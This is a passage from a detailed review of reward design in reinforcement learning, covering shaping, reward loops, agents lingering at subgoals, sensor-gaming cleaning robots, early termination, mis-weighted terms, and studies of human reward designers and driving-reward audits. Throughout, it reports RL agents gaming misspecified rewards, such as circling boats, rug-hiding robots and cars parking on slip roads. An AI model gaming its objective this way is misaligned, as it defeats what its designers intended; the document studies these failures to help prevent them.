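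Demonstrations did better than shaping on all four tasks, but the 3.3 hours for the pen also depend on shaping. People could not demonstrate the pen movement well in virtual reality without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations came from an agent that had trained for many iterations on a well-shaped reward.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a video-generating model to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward raised the model's success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. It gave little useful signal on Sokoban and FlowFree, two harder puzzles where the starting success rates were near zero.

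The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and gets the same score, none is favoured. With eight attempts per group, about 96% of groups contain both successes and failures when the success rate is 66%, but fewer than 1% do when it is 0.1%. Partial credit for getting some of the puzzle right gives the failed attempts different scores.

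When an agent can reach the goal by chance, a denser reward may only make it learn faster. The agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a crystal towards a target orientation and receives a reward of 100 for reaching it. One version of the reward also scored the direction and size of every turn, while the other subtracted a flat 1 per step. In five training runs with each version, the agent learned more slowly with the flat penalty but reached the same final performance. A laboratory that trains one such agent and then uses it for years would gain little from the denser reward.

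A fair comparison must also score both agents on the task itself, because a dense reward can rise while success does not. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) did this for two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a point. A standard method performed much worse than the paper's own method when both trained on the sparse reward. When the standard method trained on the negative distance to the target instead, this gap was 3.6 times smaller on the original sparse task, averaged over eight runs. These conditions favour shaping, because distance is close to an ideal guide for an arm in free space.

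*MVR* (2026) tested whether a benchmark's dense rewards help at all when the agent has another source of guidance, in this case a shaping reward that a vision-language model produces from video of a simulated robot. The experiment kept this visual reward but replaced the benchmark's hand-written dense reward with a signal for success alone. The success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.90 on a hammering task but fell from 0.50 to zero on a task of pushing an object backwards. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs, but both differences are large. The hand-written reward for hammering appears to have interfered with better guidance from the visual reward.

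Hand-written stages can help even an agent that already has automatic shaping. *SLOPE* (2026) describes a method that builds its own potential function. The method did significantly better when designers also divided the task into stages and rewarded each one. Encouraging general exploration worked on simple tasks, such as poking a cube, but fell well behind on complex ones. Like the Lego results, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from information about the order of the steps.

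All these comparisons make dense rewards look somewhat better than they are. A dense reward that appears in a paper has usually been revised several times, as the one for stacking bricks was, while a sparse reward needs no revision. The table above counts hours from the start of the final training run, so it leaves out the time designers spent on failed drafts.

### Rewards the agent can collect in a loop

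In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. This behaviour was easy to learn because a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

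In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a setting simple enough to repeat 50 times. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and must reach the bottom right. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each move right or down. Going straight to the goal collects about 33 in discounted added rewards, while stepping right and left between the same two squares, as in the two-state loop above, collects about 50.

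The agents given this added reward got worse as training went on. Early in training they sometimes reached the goal by accident, but later they found the loop and stopped pursuing the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues then gave other agents the same advice in potential-based form, so that going around the loop added no net reward. Those agents learned much faster than agents with no advice. The information in the added reward was good, and the error came only from how the designer had converted it into reward.

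Adding a bonus directly to the reward in the same way did less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, because that task involves repeating a loop of movements anyway. The bonus was for moving the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. It still changed the best policy, because a perfectly upright pole earns no bonus.

Designers sometimes use special rules instead to prevent loops that earn repeated rewards. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained an agent to travel through a city by moving between street-level panoramas. The agent earned early rewards starting 200 metres from the goal, and these rose to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where it counted as having arrived. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect these rewards, the designers rewarded each panorama only once, and only if the agent was getting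 closer. A longer route could still earn more, since by their formula each extra panorama 150 metres from the goal adds half a goal reward. The designers knew this, and compared agents using only the rewards for arriving.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, which occurred in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The player is meant to finish the race but scores points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

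The targets were the game's own scoring system, not an addition by OpenAI, whose researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless treats them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The distinction matters for the remedy because turning the targets into potentials would remove the agent's incentive to stay in the lagoon but give it no reason to finish the race. The score does not directly reward progress round the course, so someone would have to add a reward for that.

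### Staying at a subgoal

An agent can also exploit an auxiliary reward without a loop, by staying in a state that gives the reward at every step. Suppose the Lego task were changed so that stacking the bricks gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. A robot holding the brick with 100 steps left could collect 0.25 per step until time ran out, for a total of 25, or stack the brick at once and collect 1. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, holding would be worth about 16. An agent that knew how many steps were left would do best to hold the brick for 99 steps and stack it on the last, for a total of 25.75, and its success rate would still be perfect.

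In the real experiment, a stacked brick earned a reward of 1 at every remaining step. If the robot needs 20 of its last 100 steps to stack the brick, it earns at least 20 × 0.25 + 80 × 1 = 85, so stacking is clearly the best policy. The robot that kept holding its brick was stuck in a local optimum, which it might have escaped with better exploration. In the invented variant, holding the brick earns more than stacking it promptly, so a better learner would only discover this sooner.

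Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to prove how bad the result can get. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and from there it can move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. Performance is measured by the average reward per step.

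With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer sets the reward for the intermediate state to M/20, which is 1, to credit it for leading to the goal. The agent can then earn 1 per step by staying there, but only 21/102, or about 0.21, by going round. It therefore stays, and under the true reward it loses 1 per step, the worst result any policy can get in this environment.

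The theorem describes the designer's mistake as a mixture of reward and value. Up to scale and an added constant, the faulty reward is

(1 − β)r + βV\*

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is a number above 0 and at most 1. However small a share β the designer mixes in, the agent ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε small enough. Paying the agent for changes in V\*, the ideal potential, makes learning easy, but paying it for being in a state with a high V\* can ruin the task.

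Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely visit the states with high reward but can linger in states that are merely promising. The invented Lego variant fits because the robot can stack the brick once but hold it indefinitely. The error can also arise when no one designs the reward by hand. People choosing between two courses of action consider what is likely to follow, so a standard algorithm that infers a reward from their choices can learn V\* and treat it as the reward.

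Tracking each subgoal separately helps to catch this error. *Support2Sim* (2026), which trains simulated robots to move objects, records how often the robot lifts the object as well as how often it completes the whole task. A high lift rate with a low completion rate would show that robots were getting stuck while holding the object.

### Measuring the wrong quantity

The flipped brick resulted from a measurement error. "Raise the brick" was a sensible subgoal, but the designers' measure could increase while the brick stayed on the table. The lift test in *Support2Sim* avoids this particular error because flipping the object is not enough to pass. The test requires a sustained grasp, and the object's lowest point must stay at least 5 cm above its starting surface for a full second.

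In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (October 2026) deliberately built such an error to measure it. A cleaning robot moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and one bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, and the robot's reward is the change in that count. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

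Before training, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and the other carried it to the bin. Their sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, although the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 units on average. Covering is also quicker, so discounting later rewards favors it.

An agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor reward finished with a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and two covered squares. It made no deliveries, even though it also received a shaping reward for moving closer to the dirt or, when carrying dirt, to the bin. This shaping was potential-based, so it could not correct the fault in the sensor reward.

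Osei then subtracted 2 from the agent's reward for each square it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two units out of four, again with a sensor score of 23. This improvement is hard to attribute to the penalty because the agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. An earlier version, in which newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, moved back towards the original failure, which suggests that the demonstrations accounted for much of the improvement.

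The study proves that, in this grid, the total sensor reward equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. Each unit of dirt that leaves the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot, so nothing counts twice. This makes the gap between the sensor reward and the objective exactly measurable. A designer who can write down the penalty can therefore also write down the true objective, by subtracting the penalty from the sensor reward. In most tasks the designer can do neither, because nobody has yet anticipated errors like hiding dirt under a rug.

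The paper has two inconsistencies in its reported results. It says the second agent abandoned no dirt, but its totals include one penalised event with no covered squares, so the robot must have ended the episode with dirt on board. The first agent's final score of 23 implies that three squares had stopped looking dirty, but the paper gives a total of two. These errors do not affect the main finding. However, all the training took place on one layout, and the final comparison uses one test episode per agent.

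### Ending the episode early

Penalties can cause a different error. The designer of the doorway robot might subtract 1 per step to make it hurry, add 100 for getting out, and end the episode if the robot hits something. From 300 steps away, driving to the doorway then gives a total reward of about −200, while driving into the nearest wall after ten steps gives −10, so crashing is the best policy. The estimated advantage of crashing is even larger for an agent that has not yet found the doorway, because it predicts a loss of 1 per step until time runs out.

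Agents learning the video game Road Runner have shown similar behaviour. They get themselves killed near the end of the first level so that they can replay it for the same points instead of moving on to a harder one. An agent can also avoid a penalty by stalling the game. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded agents flying a plane in the game Riverraid for staying alive and penalised them for shooting. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so they stayed alive without needing to shoot.

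A common safeguard is to reward the agent for every step it survives. The bicycle controller in *CycleRL* (2026) receives a constant reward for staying upright, further rewards for matching a commanded speed and heading, and penalties for jerky control. Without the constant reward, the agent could easily escape the penalties by falling over. Rewarding heading instead of progress also removes the earlier incentive to ride in circles, since a circling bicycle faces the wrong way most of the time. In a task that is supposed to end, though, a survival reward gives the agent a reason not to finish, as in the variant where the robot received more reward by holding the brick. *CycleRL* acknowledges that reward shaping still requires important engineering decisions.

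### Badly weighted terms

Most practical rewards are sums of several terms, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Pan and colleagues tested the effects of wrong weights and two other faults. For each of four simulated problems (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid), they wrote a true reward and one or more faulty versions, with nine faulty versions in all. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the true ones, using neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

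Five of the nine faulty rewards led to a drop in the true reward. Wrong weights were harmful less often than the other faults. Four rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. Another four replaced or omitted something the true reward measured, and three of them did harm. The ninth measured the right quantity in too small an area, near a motorway junction, and it also did harm.

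These counts come from varying the size of the network. A Riverraid reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly did no damage as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so a designer who stopped training early would have missed the problem.

One of the traffic rewards worked tolerably with small networks but badly with larger ones. The agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway, and the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with a slight delay to the other traffic. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their own cars permanently on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway never had to slow down, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys. Four of the nine rewards produced a sudden change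 of this kind, with little warning from the results at smaller sizes.

Checking beforehand that the two rewards tend to rise and fall together would not have helped much either. In most of the harmful cases, the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation, both early in training and at the end. A correlation describes the situations that an agent has visited so far, but training pushes the agent towards unusual situations where the faulty reward is high and the true reward may not be.

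Some of the harm depends on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk, which the faulty reward measured. The true reward fell because it was based on the patient's expected bill, with a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient with good insurance might therefore consider the same policy a success.

Pan and colleagues wrote their nine rewards to study what goes wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers make harmful mistakes. The circling bicycle, the burning boat and the flipped brick cannot provide one either, since someone had to notice them and find them worth describing. People have no reason to write about a reward that worked the first time, and they may never notice an agent that does slightly the wrong thing. Even Popov and colleagues, who were frank about their failures,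 do not say how many drafts they tried. To find an error rate, researchers would need a set of rewards chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as all the rewards a group of experts writes for the same task.

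## Studies of the people who design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same small task, then checked every reward. They also surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

In the Hungry Thirsty task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

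The true objective is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true objective and the rewards that two participants submitted.

| State of the agent | True objective | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
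|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every algorithm on offer could learn from the true objective directly, so nobody needed to shape. All the same, 97% of the participants did.

### What the experts submitted

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards. The ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus, which gave all participants some incentive to choose well.

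Booth and colleagues then computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward without training an agent, so that a failure could only come from the reward or the participant's discount factor. They compared each policy's score with that of the best policy for the true objective in all 12 possible placements of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 (53%) therefore failed to encode the task.

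That percentage combines two tests of different difficulty. The first 12 participants worked on a 6-by-6 grid, and only four of them submitted a reward that worked in the hardest layout. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid, where ten succeeded. Trial and error was also a weak check on a reward, because each new agent trained in one randomly chosen layout. A participant who trained four agents saw at most four of the 12 layouts.

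#### Why drinking for ever is optimal

Participant 25 reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be hungry than thirsty. This ranking is sensible, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. But the best policy under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], is to stay at the water and drink forever.

Suppose that drinking at every step keeps thirst away. An agent that does this is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Now suppose instead that it fetches food from nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. If it is lucky and does not get thirsty on the way, a round trip earns:

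- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for walking to the food
- 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 for eating, which lasts ten steps on average and ends when thirst returns
- 9 × −1.0 = −9 for walking back hungry and thirsty
- 0.3 for the drink

The total is 2.65 over 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step, less than a third of what drinking earns. Most trips go worse than this, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 39%. If the agent turns back whenever it gets thirsty on the way out, fetching food loses about 0.08 per step on average. The agent therefore gets more reward by staying at the water, where its true score is zero.

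With food only three steps away, the two policies are nearly tied, at about 0.32 per step for fetching food and 0.30 for drinking.

Booth and colleagues trace such errors to people designing rewards myopically. In the recordings, 83% of participants chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Not being thirsty is useful only as a means to eating, so Participant 25's reward keeps the agent at a subgoal, which is the error that Marklund and colleagues analysed.

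Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Participant 23 said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. By the same calculation as before, the agent earns about 0.62 per step by fetching food in the easy layout, where the food is three steps away, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water. In the hard layout, where the food is nine steps away, fetching it earns only about 0.39 per step, so the agent does better by staying at the water.

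Half of the participants pointed to a specific error at least once before changing their reward. Others guessed, including one who decided on the best and worst states and then gave another state "some arbitrary small value".

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A reward can encode the task correctly but work well only with the algorithm or settings the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

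To measure it, they let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that obviously failed, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and summed the true score over all of training, so rewards that led to faster learning scored higher. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the agent's estimates) and compared the rankings of the rewards.

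Kendall's rank correlation measured agreement between rankings. It is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 for every comparison. Even at 0.12, two rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent about 47 steps per episode without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about six at 0.99.

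Some disagreement between discount factors is expected because changing the discount factor changes the agent's objective. At 0.5, the agent looks only about two steps ahead, but the food and water are at least three steps apart. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misalignment, alongside shaping and trial-and-error design. The learning rate does not affect which policy is best, so the correlation of 0.11 between scores at two learning rates is better evidence of overfitting. Some of that mismatch may still be noise, since each score averages only ten agents. Comparing two batches of runs with identical settings would help show how much.

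A reward's performance with one algorithm was a poor predictor of its performance with another. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that participants had tried, all valid in the easy layouts, and trained agents on each with Q-learning and three neural-network methods (A2C, PPO and DDQN). Five of the six pairwise correlations between algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth was 0.25, between A2C and PPO, both policy gradient methods. For these two, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective itself, so shaping had no benefit.

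The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The most extreme differences in a large set usually shrink on retesting, and this one did, but it was still large.

#### Did the experts overfit too?

Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They report that 15 of these participants overfitted their rewards. Participant 20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards have a similar pattern, but the second is on a much larger scale. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy, but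 it can make a neural network much harder to train.

The threshold for this count was low. A participant was counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat the submitted one by 20,000 with any one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that is four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The test also did not use the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. Some of the 15 may simply have picked a worse reward or had an unlucky set of ten runs. The experiment with 5,196 rewards is stronger evidence that overfitting happens, but those rewards came from a grid of numbers, not from designers.

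If rewards overfit to the algorithm they were tuned with, comparisons between algorithms become unreliable. A researcher who tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm, then tests an older one on the same reward, gives the new one an advantage. The same concern applies to automated searches that fix the reward before tuning the network. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one to state the problem and one to use as a setting of the learning algorithm, and judging every agent by the first.

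### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Designers might take more care with a reward they intend to publish than with one for Hungry Thirsty, a toy problem with an hour's time limit. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers omitted. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

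The review uses eight sanity checks. Designers can also apply all of them except the search for loopholes before training anything. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
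| Preference order | The return is higher for a drive that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | The reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
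| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until agents performed well |
| Incomplete description | The write-up omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, such as rewarding cars for overtaking or penalising them for leaving the centre of the lane. Such rules usually encourage good driving, but they can also prevent it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

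Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the 13 papers. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy, as potential-based shaping would. Most also judged their agents by measures other than the return. Readers therefore had little way to tell whether a car crashed because its reward was badly designed or because it had failed to learn to maximize that reward.

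Classifying a term as shaping takes some judgement, because nobody has written down the true reward for driving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and their count of 13 excludes two arguable cases.

#### Crashing or staying parked

The preference test needs less judgement. It compares the returns of two imaginary scenarios. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, which almost anyone would prefer, it stays parked.

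The paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, included a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 2 for moving fully into the wrong lane and, by Knox and colleagues' calculation, 0.00002 for a crash that wrecked the car. On a route of 1 km, a car that crosses into the wrong lane and crashes at 60 km/h after 500 metres earns

500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

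A parked car earns 0. The penalty for the crash itself cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress.

This test applied to nine of the ten papers, because collisions were impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody. The result does not mean that the agents tried to crash. Finishing the route earns 1,003 under the CARLA reward, so an agent that can finish has good reason to, but the reward gives an agent that expects to crash halfway no reason to stay parked.

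#### How much risk a reward accepts

The remaining two rewards ranked the drives correctly, but that does not show whether their collision penalties were large enough. To find out, Knox and colleagues added a third drive that reaches the destination safely. They then looked for the probability of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

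where G is the return of each drive. Rearranging gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing took about four seconds, or 20 steps, and earned 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earned −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that waited for the full 20 seconds earned −1. Therefore

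p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Under this reward, setting off is worthwhile even if the car crashes on nearly one attempt in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one collision per 0.11 km driven.

Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a collision about once per kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair to short, difficult tasks, because a human driver's kilometres include long stretches of easy road, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

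#### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from driving?

To match even the drunk teenager, the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. At the teenager's rate of one collision per 2,000 km, the car would make about 100,000 crossings per crash, and each successful crossing gives 1.8 more reward than waiting.

One objection to the test is that such a penalty could prevent learning. An untrained car that crashed on half its attempts would lose about 90,000 per attempt on average, but only 1 by staying where it was. It would learn to stay still, which is the right choice at its current skill, but it would then never gain the experience it needed to improve. On this view, researchers have good reason to penalize collisions less.

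Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start the car with a reasonably good policy or use explicit shaping. For example, the collision penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the car improves. Because the shaping is temporary, the final reward still reflects the right tolerance for risk. They add that a fixed lenient penalty suits only one stage of learning, since a car that drives better needs a heavier penalty to keep improving.

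The reply is convincing about what the final reward should be. It is less clear whether cars can learn this way in practice, and Knox and colleagues leave demonstrating that to later work. A good driver would receive the full penalty only once in many thousands of attempts, so the problem of learning from rare rewards returns.

#### What trial and error fails to catch

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. This may explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes such as the circling bicycle. A designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward. But if the car always sets off, its behavior doesn't show that the reward ranks a crash above staying parked, so the designer doesn't correct that error.

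They accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, since this changes only how the agent learns. A designer may also revise the true reward if watching an agent reveals something about the task that the designer had not considered.

Writing the true reward is hard even without shaping. Suppose taxis earn reward in proportion to how much of each route they complete. One taxi always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both earn the same on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

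Combining different outcomes raises further questions, such as how to weigh delay against risk. One proposal in the article is to express every outcome in money. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

### Later audits and user studies

The two studies cover a narrow range of designers and tasks. Booth and colleagues tested one toy domain, and their 30 experts included 22 doctoral and master's students and seven undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, published from 2017 to 2020.

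In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) looked at driving rewards again and found similar practices. Most papers added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and many of those that weighted the terms set the weights by hand. None adjusted the reward to the driving context. The review includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues had examined closely, so it is not an independent replication. Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating rewards other than the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

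Rewards shared by many researchers can also be faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Simple scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned at least 75% of the reward for walking or crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies also earned at least 75%, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The study had only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, but few people would consider rocking in place to be successful crawling.

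People without expertise also make many errors. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot or car completing simple tasks and asked them to specify each task both as a set of goals and as a table of rewards. In the main study, 53% of the rewards and 82% of the goals were wrong. People often listed temporary steps as goals, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. When new videos made it clearer which facts had stopped being true, the error rates fell to 33% for rewards and 27% for goals, though only five people took part.

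The 53% happens to match the figure from Hungry Thirsty, but the tasks were much easier. They were deterministic and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so there was less opportunity for small rewards to accumulate in unexpected ways.

Two studies tested whether designers do better with a numerical check. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A domain expert ranks several recorded attempts at the task. A program then ranks the same attempts by their return under the proposed reward and computes Kendall's correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means full agreement. The score requires no training runs, and it reflects how rewards add up over an attempt, which most participants in Hungry Thirsty had ignored.

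Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, with and without the score. Without it, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. With it, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% when a chart was added. However, the "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's true metric, so the participants had very good information about the right answer.

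In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test using a human expert's judgements. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. For each of 15 pairs of recorded landings, all of them saw which landing the expert preferred and the return that their current weights gave to each. Six also saw the alignment score.

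Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what would result if one of the five people wrote a perfect reward and the other four failed completely.

The score did not save much work. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, although they reported less effort and frustration with the score. It also required human judgements, and for Lunar Lander one of the researchers reviewed 148 pairs of video clips by hand.

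## Rewards for robot navigation

A robot's distance from its goal is a convenient measure of progress, and designers usually need it anyway to test whether the robot has arrived. But straight-line distance ignores obstacles. If the only route starts by leading away from the goal, a reward based on straight-line distance penalises the first steps along it and favours staying still.

### A goal behind a wall

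In the grid below, R is the robot, G is the goal and # is a wall. The goal is only three cells away, but the robot is inside a U-shaped wall whose closed end faces the goal.

```
. . . . . . .
. # # # # . .
. . . R # . G
. # # # # . .
. . . . . . .
```

The robot moves one cell at a time, and its shortest route takes 13 steps: three left, two up, six right and two down. Over the first five steps, the straight-line distance to the goal rises from 3 to about 6.3, and it does not fall below 3 until the ninth step.

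Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and that any other attempt scores the negative of its final distance from the goal. Staying by the wall scores −3. An attempt that follows the right route but stops after five steps scores −6.3, and stopping anywhere in the first eight steps scores worse than staying by the wall. Going all the way round is still the best behaviour, but staying by the wall is a local optimum.

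If the designer uses minus the straight-line distance as a potential, with a discount factor of 0.99, the first step to the left earns 3 − 0.99 × 4 = −0.96, while pushing against the wall earns 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03. Over a complete run, the discounted sum of the added rewards is 3 whether the robot goes round or stays by the wall forever, as the theorem on potentials guarantees. Going round therefore has the higher total, because it also earns the goal reward, worth 0.89 after discounting. However, a learner that judges actions by their early rewards will prefer pushing against the wall.

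If the potential is minus the number of remaining steps, the first step to the left earns 13 − 0.99 × 12 = 1.12 and pushing against the wall earns 0.13. Every later step along the route also earns more than 1. The table shows the final score under the first reward and the discounted totals, including any goal reward, under the two potentials.

| Behaviour | Minus final distance | Straight-line potential | Walking-distance potential |
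|---|---|---|---|
| Staying by the wall for five steps | −3 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Following the route for five steps | −6.3 | −3.0 | 5.4 |
| Staying by the wall indefinitely | −3 | 3 | 13 |
| Following the route to the goal | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 |

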